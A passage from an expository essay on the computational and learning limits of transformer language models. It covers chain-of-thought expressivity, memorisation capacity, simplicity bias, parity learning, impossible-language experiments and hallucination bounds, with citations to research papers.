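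Feng and colleagues obtained similar results for arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime (as hours do at 12). If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a network of fixed depth that answers directly must grow faster than any power of the problem's length. If the network writes out its steps, five layers of constant width are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, although some weights need larger values for longer problems. Each written token sends the computation through the layers again, so the effective depth grows with the length of the chain. In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60% accuracy. Models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled somewhat longer problems than those in training.

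How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, established the following for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems a computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits |
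| About n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the five cups |
| Some power of n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most some power of n |

The lower two rows follow from the result TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)), which means that some transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps by writing about t(n) tokens. The proof assumes numbers with logarithmically many bits and an idealised form of attention, which splits its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest. It also requires two small changes to the standard design, one to which tokens attention can access and one to how the layers rescale their numbers.

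The result in the last row is more limited in practice than it looks. A method that takes n² steps on a 10,000-token problem needs 100 million written tokens, 100 times what fits in a million-token context window.

### One network for every program

In the proofs so far, the weights depend on the problem. We learn little from these proofs about prompting, because a user has to take the weights as they are. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, fixed the weights and changed only the prompt. They proved that a single finite transformer Γ can compute every computable function φ, given the right prompt. Each φ has a prompt π that works for every input x on which φ is defined. Given π followed by x, Γ writes a finite chain of thought and then φ(x).

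The prompt in this proof is a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The machine has seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. The network has a vocabulary of only 23 tokens. It writes down every action as it carries out the program, and uses attention over this record to determine what the tapes now hold. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t tokens.

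Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such a network follows fairly easily from older results. A Python interpreter is also one fixed program that can compute any computable function, given the right text. They add an explicit construction and a count of the resources it needs. But whoever writes the prompt must already know how to compute the function, so the theorem is about following instructions. It doesn't cover a user who gives a model six examples and hopes it will work out the rule.

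Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic and hard attention, which uses only the best-matching token, while real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all the tokens. Later work has closed much of this gap. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with a chain of thought can also compute anything a Turing machine can. For arbitrary inputs, their construction needs a position code that reflects the distance between tokens.

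*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also lowers the precision, so that the number of bits in the transformer's attention weights has to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length. For a trillion steps, the logarithm is about 40 and its logarithm is about 5. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) lists constructions that need only a constant number of bits, under suitable assumptions.

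The assumption about length is harder to remove, because a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. If the context window must hold the full record of the computation, a window of a million tokens allows at most about a million steps, which a laptop performs in roughly a thousandth of a second. A model can run longer computations if it summarises its notes and continues from the summary, or if the software around it provides an external memory. That software then partly determines what the whole system can compute.

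### How much the weights can hold

The amount of information a model can store is a separate limit. Researchers measure it by training a model on random sequences. These contain no rule to discover, so the model can only get better at predicting a particular sequence by storing part of it. If a sequence takes 704 bits to write down, but only 200 using the trained model's predictions, the model has stored 504 bits of it.

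Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight, measured on random sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier used made-up facts and estimated about 2 bits per weight, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). A model with 13 billion weights would hold about 5.9 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight, or about 3.3 gigabytes at 2 bits.

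These figures depend a lot on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model is left unchanged, and found 2 bits per weight in one case, which it treats as a lower bound. In several runs with a lot of data, the measured capacity was zero because training stopped before the adapter had stored enough of any one sequence to count. Capacity estimates therefore partly reflect how much was stored in the training time available.

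Even the highest figure is small compared with the training data. Talkie was trained on 20 tokens per weight, so at 3.6 bits per weight it has room for about 0.18 bits per token. It can't have memorised more than a small fraction of that text word for word, and most of what it learned from the rest must be more general. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised data until they were full, and only then began to generalise.

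A rule usually takes up very little of this space. The lookup table for the cups has 1,200 entries of about seven bits each, so it would fit into roughly 2,300 weights at 3.6 bits per weight. Without the rule, a model would have to store a separate answer for each of the 10²⁰ possible lists of 20 swaps.

Storage becomes an obstacle when a concept has no short description, as with an arbitrary sorting of objects described by 20 yes-or-no features. A 13-billion-weight model can store about 45,000 such sortings. With 40 features, one sorting takes about a trillion bits, more than 20 times what the model can hold. But these sortings have no pattern, so they don't count against the claim.

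Storing large numbers of facts is a more practical concern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A model that can look facts up doesn't need to memorise them all.

### What the Turing-machine argument establishes

Hassabis's remark that foundation models are approximate Turing machines describes the design fairly well. With enough room to write, a transformer with suitable weights can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and the proofs of 2025 and 2026 use assumptions much closer to real models than the early proofs did. In principle, then, transformers can represent any concept that a computer can apply, so anyone who says they could never represent some computable rule needs to specify a limit on their size or on how much they may write.

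No computer can apply every concept correctly in all cases. "Programs that eventually stop" is a clear category, but Turing proved that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into those that stop and those that run forever. The claim that a model can learn any concept is therefore false if taken literally, but this is a weak objection because nobody has shown that people can sort all programs correctly either.

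The more serious limitation is that these proofs don't show that a network can learn what it can compute. Researchers chose the weights by hand, knowing what they wanted the network to compute. The proofs don't imply that training on text would find those weights, or that GPT-6 or Claude has them. The prompts have the same problem. Qiu and colleagues' theorem gives no method for finding the right prompt from examples, and even 100 tokens from their vocabulary of 23 can form about 10¹³⁶ different prompts. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use written steps well. Negative results do apply to learning, because if no setting of the weights computes a concept, training can't find one.

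The joke programming languages show how wide this gap can be. Qiu and colleagues' instructions closely resemble those of Brainfuck, which also do little more than move along a tape, make small changes to a cell, and jump. A transformer with the right weights can run programs of this kind without error, yet the models that Sharma and Chopra tested could seldom write one that worked.

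## Will training find the concept?

Training has to find the right weights from examples alone. Many rules fit any given set of examples, so every learner needs some preference among them. Whether training finds a concept depends largely on how well the concept suits that preference and on whether a half-learned version is useful.

### Why examples can't settle a rule

The earlier example had eight kinds of object, each red or blue, small or large, and round or square. A rule for using a word like "tarvel" determines whether the word applies to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After a learner has seen the answers for seven kinds, two rules still fit, and they differ only on the eighth. Any guess about the eighth is right under one of those rules and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner is therefore right about the unseen kind exactly half the time.

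David Wolpert proved the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that all learners average 50% on cases they have not seen, across every possible way of sorting cases into two groups.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove by counting that the rules fitting a learner's data are split evenly among the possible answers to any unseen case. If there are n cases with k possible answers each, and the learner has seen m of them, then k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of those give any one answer to a given unseen case. Their example is a rule that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. The learner has seen that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves, and must predict what 0 maps to.

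Nearly everyone will say that 0 stays 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. One of them is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with numbers that wrap around at 19, and it turns 0 into 9. That rule looks contrived, but the data don't show that it is. Restricting the choice to a small family of rules doesn't help either, because the contrived rule belongs to a family of 361 members, and so does "leave the number alone".

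A learner needs some preference among rules before the data arrive, because experience alone can't teach it which rules to expect. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a list of past problems is just another set of examples, so the same count applies to the next problem on the list. They extend the point to evolution. Suppose each creature in a huge population is born with a rule drawn evenly from all the possible ones, and only those with the right answers for 4, 8 and 11 survive the first three days. On the fourth day the survivors do no better than chance.

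### Why learning works anyway

The theorem gives every rule equal weight, but the problems people care about come from a tiny, unusually orderly fraction of the possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints a given string of data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. Fewer than one random string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including photographs and tables of figures, most of the labels shrank far below the size that random ones would need.

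Neural networks are biased towards simple rules even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) showed this with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules, nearly all of which the network can represent. With random weights, some rules came up often, whereas the same rule would almost never come up twice if all rules were equally likely. All of the frequent rules were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shrink their lists of answers a lot. After training, the network's error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the rule it was supposed to learn.

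The bias also appears where nobody designed it in. Goldblum and colleagues gave image-recognition networks tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks, rearranged as pictures, and the networks still generalised. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained networks of the same type, with random weights, shared the bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes settings in which the bias breaks down, but people seldom use those settings in practice.

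This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, but a bias towards simple rules leads the learner to the wrong concept exactly when a simpler one also fits the examples. If the examples leave out the small blue ball, for instance, the learner will choose "red", which is right for a word that just means red but wrong for "tarvel".

"Simple" is also hard to define, because the length of a description depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference counts as a preference for short descriptions in some language. They suggest asking instead how accessible a rule is from what the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words are enough to identify it for someone who knows the play by heart. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that only a learner with information about the answer already built in can beat an ideal learner of this kind. The ideal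 learner can't be built, because it would have to consider every possible program. They suggest that leading AI systems roughly approximate it, but they call their evidence preliminary. In practice, a rule that a person can state in five words may not be simple for a network, and if pretraining has already supplied the parts of a long-looking rule, the network may learn it easily.

### Networks can fit noise perfectly

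A network can prefer simple rules and still be able to store complicated ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this by replacing the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so that one picture of a frog might be labeled a truck and another a ship. The same training procedure, with the same settings, fitted the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once the fitting had started. The networks were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the error rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

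*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this bothered theorists. The networks could fit almost any labels, yet with the true labels they also did well on new photographs. This contradicted the textbook account, in which a learner generalises because it can express only a limited set of rules, none of which would match random labels. The usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions did not explain the result either, because the networks generalised without them.

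Perfect performance on the training examples is almost no evidence that a network has learned a concept, because the network would score just as well if there were no concept to learn.

### A simple rule that training can hardly find

Training has difficulty finding some concepts even though the model can represent them, they are short to state, and a handful of examples is enough to identify them. The standard case is parity. Each example is a row of 50 random bits, labeled "odd" if an odd number of the bits in five secret positions are 1, and "even" otherwise. The secret positions are the same in every example.

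There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five positions out of 50. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so about one is left after 21 examples, and the chance that any are left after 40 is about two in a million. A laptop could test every choice in a few seconds. If the labels contain no errors, it is even faster to treat each example as an equation and solve 50 or so of them together.

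Training instead improves the weights in small steps, which works when partial knowledge makes the network's guesses more accurate. All four red kinds of object are tarvels but only one of the four blue kinds is, so a network that gives redness a little weight guesses better, and training increases that weight. With parity, partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows four of the five secret bits still has an even chance of being wrong, because the fifth decides the answer. No single bit or group of up to four bits correlates with the label, so training has almost nothing to follow.

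*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) states that methods that learn from correlations need on the order of nᵏ examples to find k secret bits among n. For five bits among 50, that is about 300 million examples, give or take a constant factor, although 40 are enough to determine which bits they are. With ten secret bits, about a dozen more examples would still be enough, but the bound rises to around 10¹⁷.

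*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that a variety of networks do learn small versions of the parity problem. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then suddenly jumps, after a number of steps close to the theoretical minimum. The paper's analysis shows that the networks improve gradually before the jump, rather than finding the solution by chance. The average gradient differs very slightly between secret and ordinary positions, and training amplifies that difference while the error rate stays the same. A flat learning curve is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems, although with many secret positions training would take too long to be practical.

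Transformers have an additional problem when changing any one bit of a long row changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer that computes such a function must have its weights in a very steep minimum, where a slight change to them sharply increases the penalty. Training moves in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to end up there. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts a proof that one simplified kind of transformer can't compute parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that more realistic kinds can, but that practical models still consistently fail to learn it on long inputs.

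Most real concepts have features that are informative on their own, as suckling is for mammals. The check digit at the end of a credit card number is an exception, because someone who knows all but one of the other digits can still only guess it. People usually learn the rule for it by having it explained.

### Steps and easier examples

Explanations help networks too. Suppose each training example also includes the intermediate steps, giving the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, four and five. There are 1,225 pairs of positions that could produce the first parity. Each later parity depends on the previous one and one new bit, which has at most 48 possible positions. The four steps together involve 1,366 candidates instead of 2.1 million.

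Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved how much intermediate results help a one-layer transformer learn parity. Any training method that uses finite-precision gradients (the directions that lower the penalty) needs a great many updates without them, but a single update is enough if the model trains on them and each reasoning step starts from the correct previous step (teacher forcing). A model that has to build on its own steps can still learn efficiently if extra data let it check them.

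*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends the result to reinforcement learning, which learns all the chain-of-thought steps at once, as fine-tuning with teacher forcing does. Fine-tuning without teacher forcing fails because noise from the later steps disrupts the learning of the earlier ones. If a filter holds back the later steps, the model learns one step per update. For long inputs, the loss minimum is also far less steep when the model can write a chain of thought.

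These proofs depend on a teacher who has already solved the problem, because writing out the working requires knowing the five secret positions. The network does learn the concept and will apply the rule correctly to new rows of bits, but it learns the concept from the teacher rather than discovering it.

Giving a model room to write doesn't by itself remove the barrier. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) measures how many parts of the input a learner has to consider together before they reveal anything about the answer. When that number is high, a transformer trained from scratch fails, even if it has space for intermediate steps but no guidance on what to put there. Training on fully worked steps solves that problem, but the model may then do badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. The paper reports more success with a format in which the model works out each state from the previous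 one, as one would track the cups by writing down the row after every swap.

Several more recent methods need less from the teacher. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the model sees part of a worked solution and completes the rest. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity turns it into a two-bit parity, which the model can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the input. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) uses the shorter parities as a series of preparatory tasks. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, the model gets no written steps. It trains on the parity of the first few bits, then adds one bit at a time, and at each stage it produces an internal token that the next stage can build on. This did substantially better than the same data ordering without the tokens, though somebody still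 has to supply the answers to the shorter problems.

One remedy, which requires no knowledge of the secret bits, is to train the network on examples with few 1s first. Suppose each bit in these examples is 1 only 5% of the time. The label is then "odd" for about 20% of them. Among those in which a particular secret bit is 1, the label is "odd" for 83%, because the other four secret bits are probably all 0. Among those in which an ordinary bit is 1, the figure stays at 20%. The network can therefore identify each secret bit separately, then move on to the harder examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that in some conditions a small network trained in this order learns parities that even a larger network can't learn from the same mixture in unsorted order without more training steps.

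Whether training can find a concept therefore depends on how the concept is taught as well as on the concept itself. The same parity function can be infeasible, difficult or trivial to learn, depending on what accompanies the examples.

### Languages that nobody could speak

Parity is an artificial case. A more natural one, which linguists have debated, is whether language models learn human languages more easily than languages no human could acquire.

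The standard example of a rule that is impossible in a human language is one that counts words. English turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" by moving the main clause's "will" to the front, wherever it stands in the sentence. Hunter (2024) explains in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that the rule can't be to move the third word, because "The dog in the corner will bark" would then become "In the dog the corner will bark?" Rules based on groupings of words, such as clauses, are found throughout human languages, and linguists know of no language with a rule that can only be stated by counting.

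Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). People, in their view, are born with a universal grammar that restricts which languages they can learn, which lets children learn so fast. Their criticism is unusual because it comes close to granting that the models can learn anything. They called the programs unlimited in what they can "learn", though they added that by this they meant memorise. They objected that we can learn nothing about human beings from a learner without limits.

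Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, put the claim to an experiment. They took about 100 million words of English, roughly what a child might encounter, and rewrote them in various ways:

- In the shuffled languages, the tokens of each sentence came in a different order. The order was random every time, or fixed for each sentence length, or fixed within windows of three, five or ten tokens. In one version, every second token came first and the rest followed.
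- In the reversed languages, the whole sentence ran backwards, or only the part after a marker placed at random.
- In the counting languages, a marker for singular or plural replaced the verb's ending and stood four tokens or four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

Each family had a control language that stayed close to English and used the same markers where needed. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 design with a little over 100 million weights, from scratch on each language. They trained five models per language, each from different random starting weights, for 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text. They then measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

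The control had the lowest perplexity in every family, and the differences were clear after about 500 steps. Random shuffling had the highest perplexity, followed by the orders fixed for each sentence length, and then by shuffling within windows, where wider windows were harder. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the counting languages were closer still.

Because those last gaps were so small, Kallini and colleagues tested the counting markers directly. GPT-2 predicted a marker best when it came straight after the verb, but it also learned to predict one four tokens later and, somewhat less reliably, four words later. The researchers also copied the network's internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, to trace how information about number moved through the network. The route was similar in all three languages, but the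 model trained on the English-like one developed it sooner, at about 1,500 steps. So GPT-2 could learn a rule that no human language has, though more slowly and less accurately than the English-like one.

Their explanation is that words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages, and that training a model to predict the next token favours patterns of this kind. This fits the ranking quite well, because shuffling over a wide window scatters related words, while reversing a sentence keeps them just as close together.

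### How much the gaps show

Random shuffling should be set aside because no learner, human or otherwise, could predict a random choice among the roughly 3.6 million possible orders of ten different words. As Bowers and Mitchell say, that language has no structure to learn. The other languages are a fairer test because the original English can always be recovered from them. They therefore contain the same information, and a perfect predictor would do equally well on both. A gap between a model's performance on English and on these languages reflects something the model failed to learn.

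Bowers and Mitchell also object to the next hardest case, in which every sentence length has its own arbitrary order. They argue that the model is in effect learning dozens of random languages at once, which would be harder under any theory. They add that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner will be bad at something, so failures on a few languages prove little. In their view, successes on impossible languages refute the idea that the model learns as people do.

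Hunter's more specific criticism of the counting languages is that the comparison mixes up counting with distance. The marker is next to the verb in the English-like control but four places away in the counting versions. A better comparison would put the marker at the end of the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". That position is also some way from the verb, but it depends on how the words are grouped, and no fixed count would always find it. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects to the ranking itself, arguing that there is no solid theory of what makes one impossible language more impossible than another.

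Later studies used more languages and got less consistent results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than any of its scrambled versions at every point in training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference could be due to chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps faded as training went on.

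Real and impossible languages were less clearly separated when compared across languages. English shuffled in windows of three was easier for the model than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A simple classifier that used only perplexity to tell real languages from impossible ones scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. Yang and colleagues also rearranged the words inside noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". These were no harder for the models than orders that do occur. All the versions with regularised word order were easier than the original text, probably because real languages have occasional exceptions to their word-order rules. But on a separate test of which version of a sentence the models assigned higher probability to, those trained on the real languages generalised better than those trained on the unknown orders.

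Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, after testing nine languages, each altered in six ways. The real language was easier to learn than the altered version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). In most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided. Reversing whole sentences, or swapping the first word with the third, did not make the language harder to learn in seven of the nine cases.

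It isn't clear why the results differ. Ziv and colleagues used text from Wikipedia, split it into tokens at the spaces, and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini and colleagues had used. They admit that such choices could change the result, but argue that a sound method shouldn't depend on them. That seems right, and it applies to their own result too. In their study, swapping neighbouring tokens made languages harder more consistently than any other change, doing so in eight out of nine. For Yang and colleagues it was among the mildest changes, and the only one that ever failed to make a language harder. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that reversing text roughly doubled GPT-2's final penalty, from 0.83 to 1.81, while others had found hardly any difference. It had only one training run per language, so it is weak evidence.

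### Larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the exercise with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two families of open models from Meta and Alibaba. They report how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on the matching control:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
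|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order every time | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Every second token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The gaps shrink towards the right, except for random order, which is unlearnable. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar.

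The numbers support the first half of that better than the second, and size may not be the main reason. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many weights as the larger Llama model, yet its gaps are smaller in every row. Within the Qwen family, the gaps are only moderately smaller in a model 28 times as large. The Llama and Qwen models had also been pretrained on a vast amount of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered English. A model already trained on English needs to learn little beyond the rearrangement. This is a good sign for anyone who wants to teach such a model an odd format, but it doesn't show that a large network with random weights would learn scrambled English as easily as English. Even the largest model had a gap of 17% when the order depended on sentence length.

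### Where the two sides stand

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) still argue, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, that the models learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones and are therefore useless for linguistics. They cite Ziv and colleagues and another study, both of which found that models handle backwards English as well as ordinary English. But Kallini and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues all found clear gaps between possible languages and those whose word order is fixed by sentence length. Bolhuis and colleagues attribute such differences to the complexity of the altered languages. Bowers and Mitchell conclude more cautiously that models often learn both kinds equally well, and that where they don't, the impossible language was more complex or random.

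Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, claim less than the 2024 headline might suggest. They acknowledge that the evidence isn't uniform, and want to use both successes and failures to work out which features of a model make human languages easy for it to learn. For instance, a transformer has in effect a perfect memory for the words in its context window, and weakening that memory might make its preferences more like a human's. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that the preference for real languages is unsurprising, since people designed these models to learn real languages.

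Futrell and Mahowald, who also worked on the 2024 experiments, describe the models' biases as soft in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). The network can represent a huge range of rules, as the random-label experiments showed, but training reaches some more easily than others. They reject the claim that a good model of human learning must fail to learn impossible languages, and doubt that people would fail to learn them. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment in support of the opposing view, because brain scans showed that a network including Broca's area, a region involved in language, responded differently to the impossible rules.

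## Does the training material contain the concept?

Most of the altered languages kept all the information in the original English, but training data often lack information a model would need. If nothing in the data bears on a question, the model can't learn the answer from them, even with a better network or a longer training run.

### Birthdays and house rules

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Nothing about Kalai's name, job or publications determines the date, so a model can learn it only from text that states it.

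The share of birthday statements that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will get birthdays wrong. Suppose the text states a birthday ten times: five times for Einstein, three times for Marie Curie, and once each for two people with short obituaries. The once-seen share is two in ten, or 20%. If one of the ten statements is hidden at random and used as a test question, there is a 20% chance that it came from an obituary, in which case the other nine don't help. The once-seen share therefore estimates how often a new question will concern someone who has never come up, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For those people every date is equally likely, so a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always guesses will get about 20% of new questions wrong, even if it remembers every birthday it has read.

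Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. For larger collections, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the once-seen share, E is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of statements in the training data. With 100 million statements and s at 20%, the second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, which leaves 18% minus δ. With a million statements the third term alone is about 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker. They also give a method whose error rate, at 100 million statements, is at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

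The theorem's practical meaning depends mostly on δ, which measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's confidence and the data. To compute it for birthdays, one takes the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and compares how often they appear in the model's output and in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large if the training text usually gives a date.

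So the theorem covers models that have only been through pretraining and imitate their training text well. It doesn't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent a birthday. They attribute much of the continued guessing to tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose that tests instruct the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% sure, and deduct nine points for each wrong answer.

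*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which makes an earlier version of the argument, contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that a systematic method can settle. The product of 48,317 and 291 may not appear in any text, but a model that has learned long multiplication can still work it out. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the earlier guarantee is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. A further assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen facts removes that problem.

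Birthdays have no pattern, so none of this contradicts the claim that models can learn anything with a pattern. But many concepts contain an arbitrary fact. For example, an employer may require two signatures on any expense claim above £75. This rule is a concept because it applies to new claims every week, but nobody could deduce the £75 threshold. Similarly, nothing about the sound of "snerp" connects it with cold tea. Somebody has to give the model these facts, in training or in the prompt. That is usually easy if somebody notices that a fact is missing before the model fills in a plausible figure.

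### The octopus and the map

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning is a relation between words and something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can reply convincingly by praising the idea. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and it can't send her any useful advice.

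The bear is a slightly unfair test, because this octopus has read only the conversation of two people. A language model has read many accounts of bears and sticks, and can give roughly the advice that a well-read person who had never met a bear would give. This doesn't refute the argument, though, because a learner might still read everything and have no idea what any of it refers to.

The example of a map shows how far text can go. Suppose the octopus reads a table of the straight-line distances between 20 English towns. It can draw an accurate map of them, though the map may be rotated or mirrored. If it also reads that Leeds is north of Sheffield and Hull is east of Leeds, it can label the directions. It now knows almost everything about the layout of the towns and can work out facts that were not in any message, such as which town is nearest the midpoint of two others, but it doesn't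 know which way to swim to get to Hull.

Language models seem to recover structure like this. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a linear formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained on text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had found in 2021 that text-trained models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours, with a better match for warm colours than for cool ones. Likewise, people blind from birth have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people, according to work cited in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

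Colour and geography may be favourable cases, however, because people write about them so much. Xu and colleagues covered a wider range of experience with about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings were for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were for how much people experience the thing through each of six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body), or through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human volunteers.

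They then compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. For the seven qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement, the models matched or exceeded the agreement between people in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those were by GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. The table gives some of the gaps, in standard deviations, between how well people agreed with each other and how well the models agreed with people. Zero means the model agreed with people as well as another person would, and a negative number means it agreed better.

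| How much people experience the word through | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
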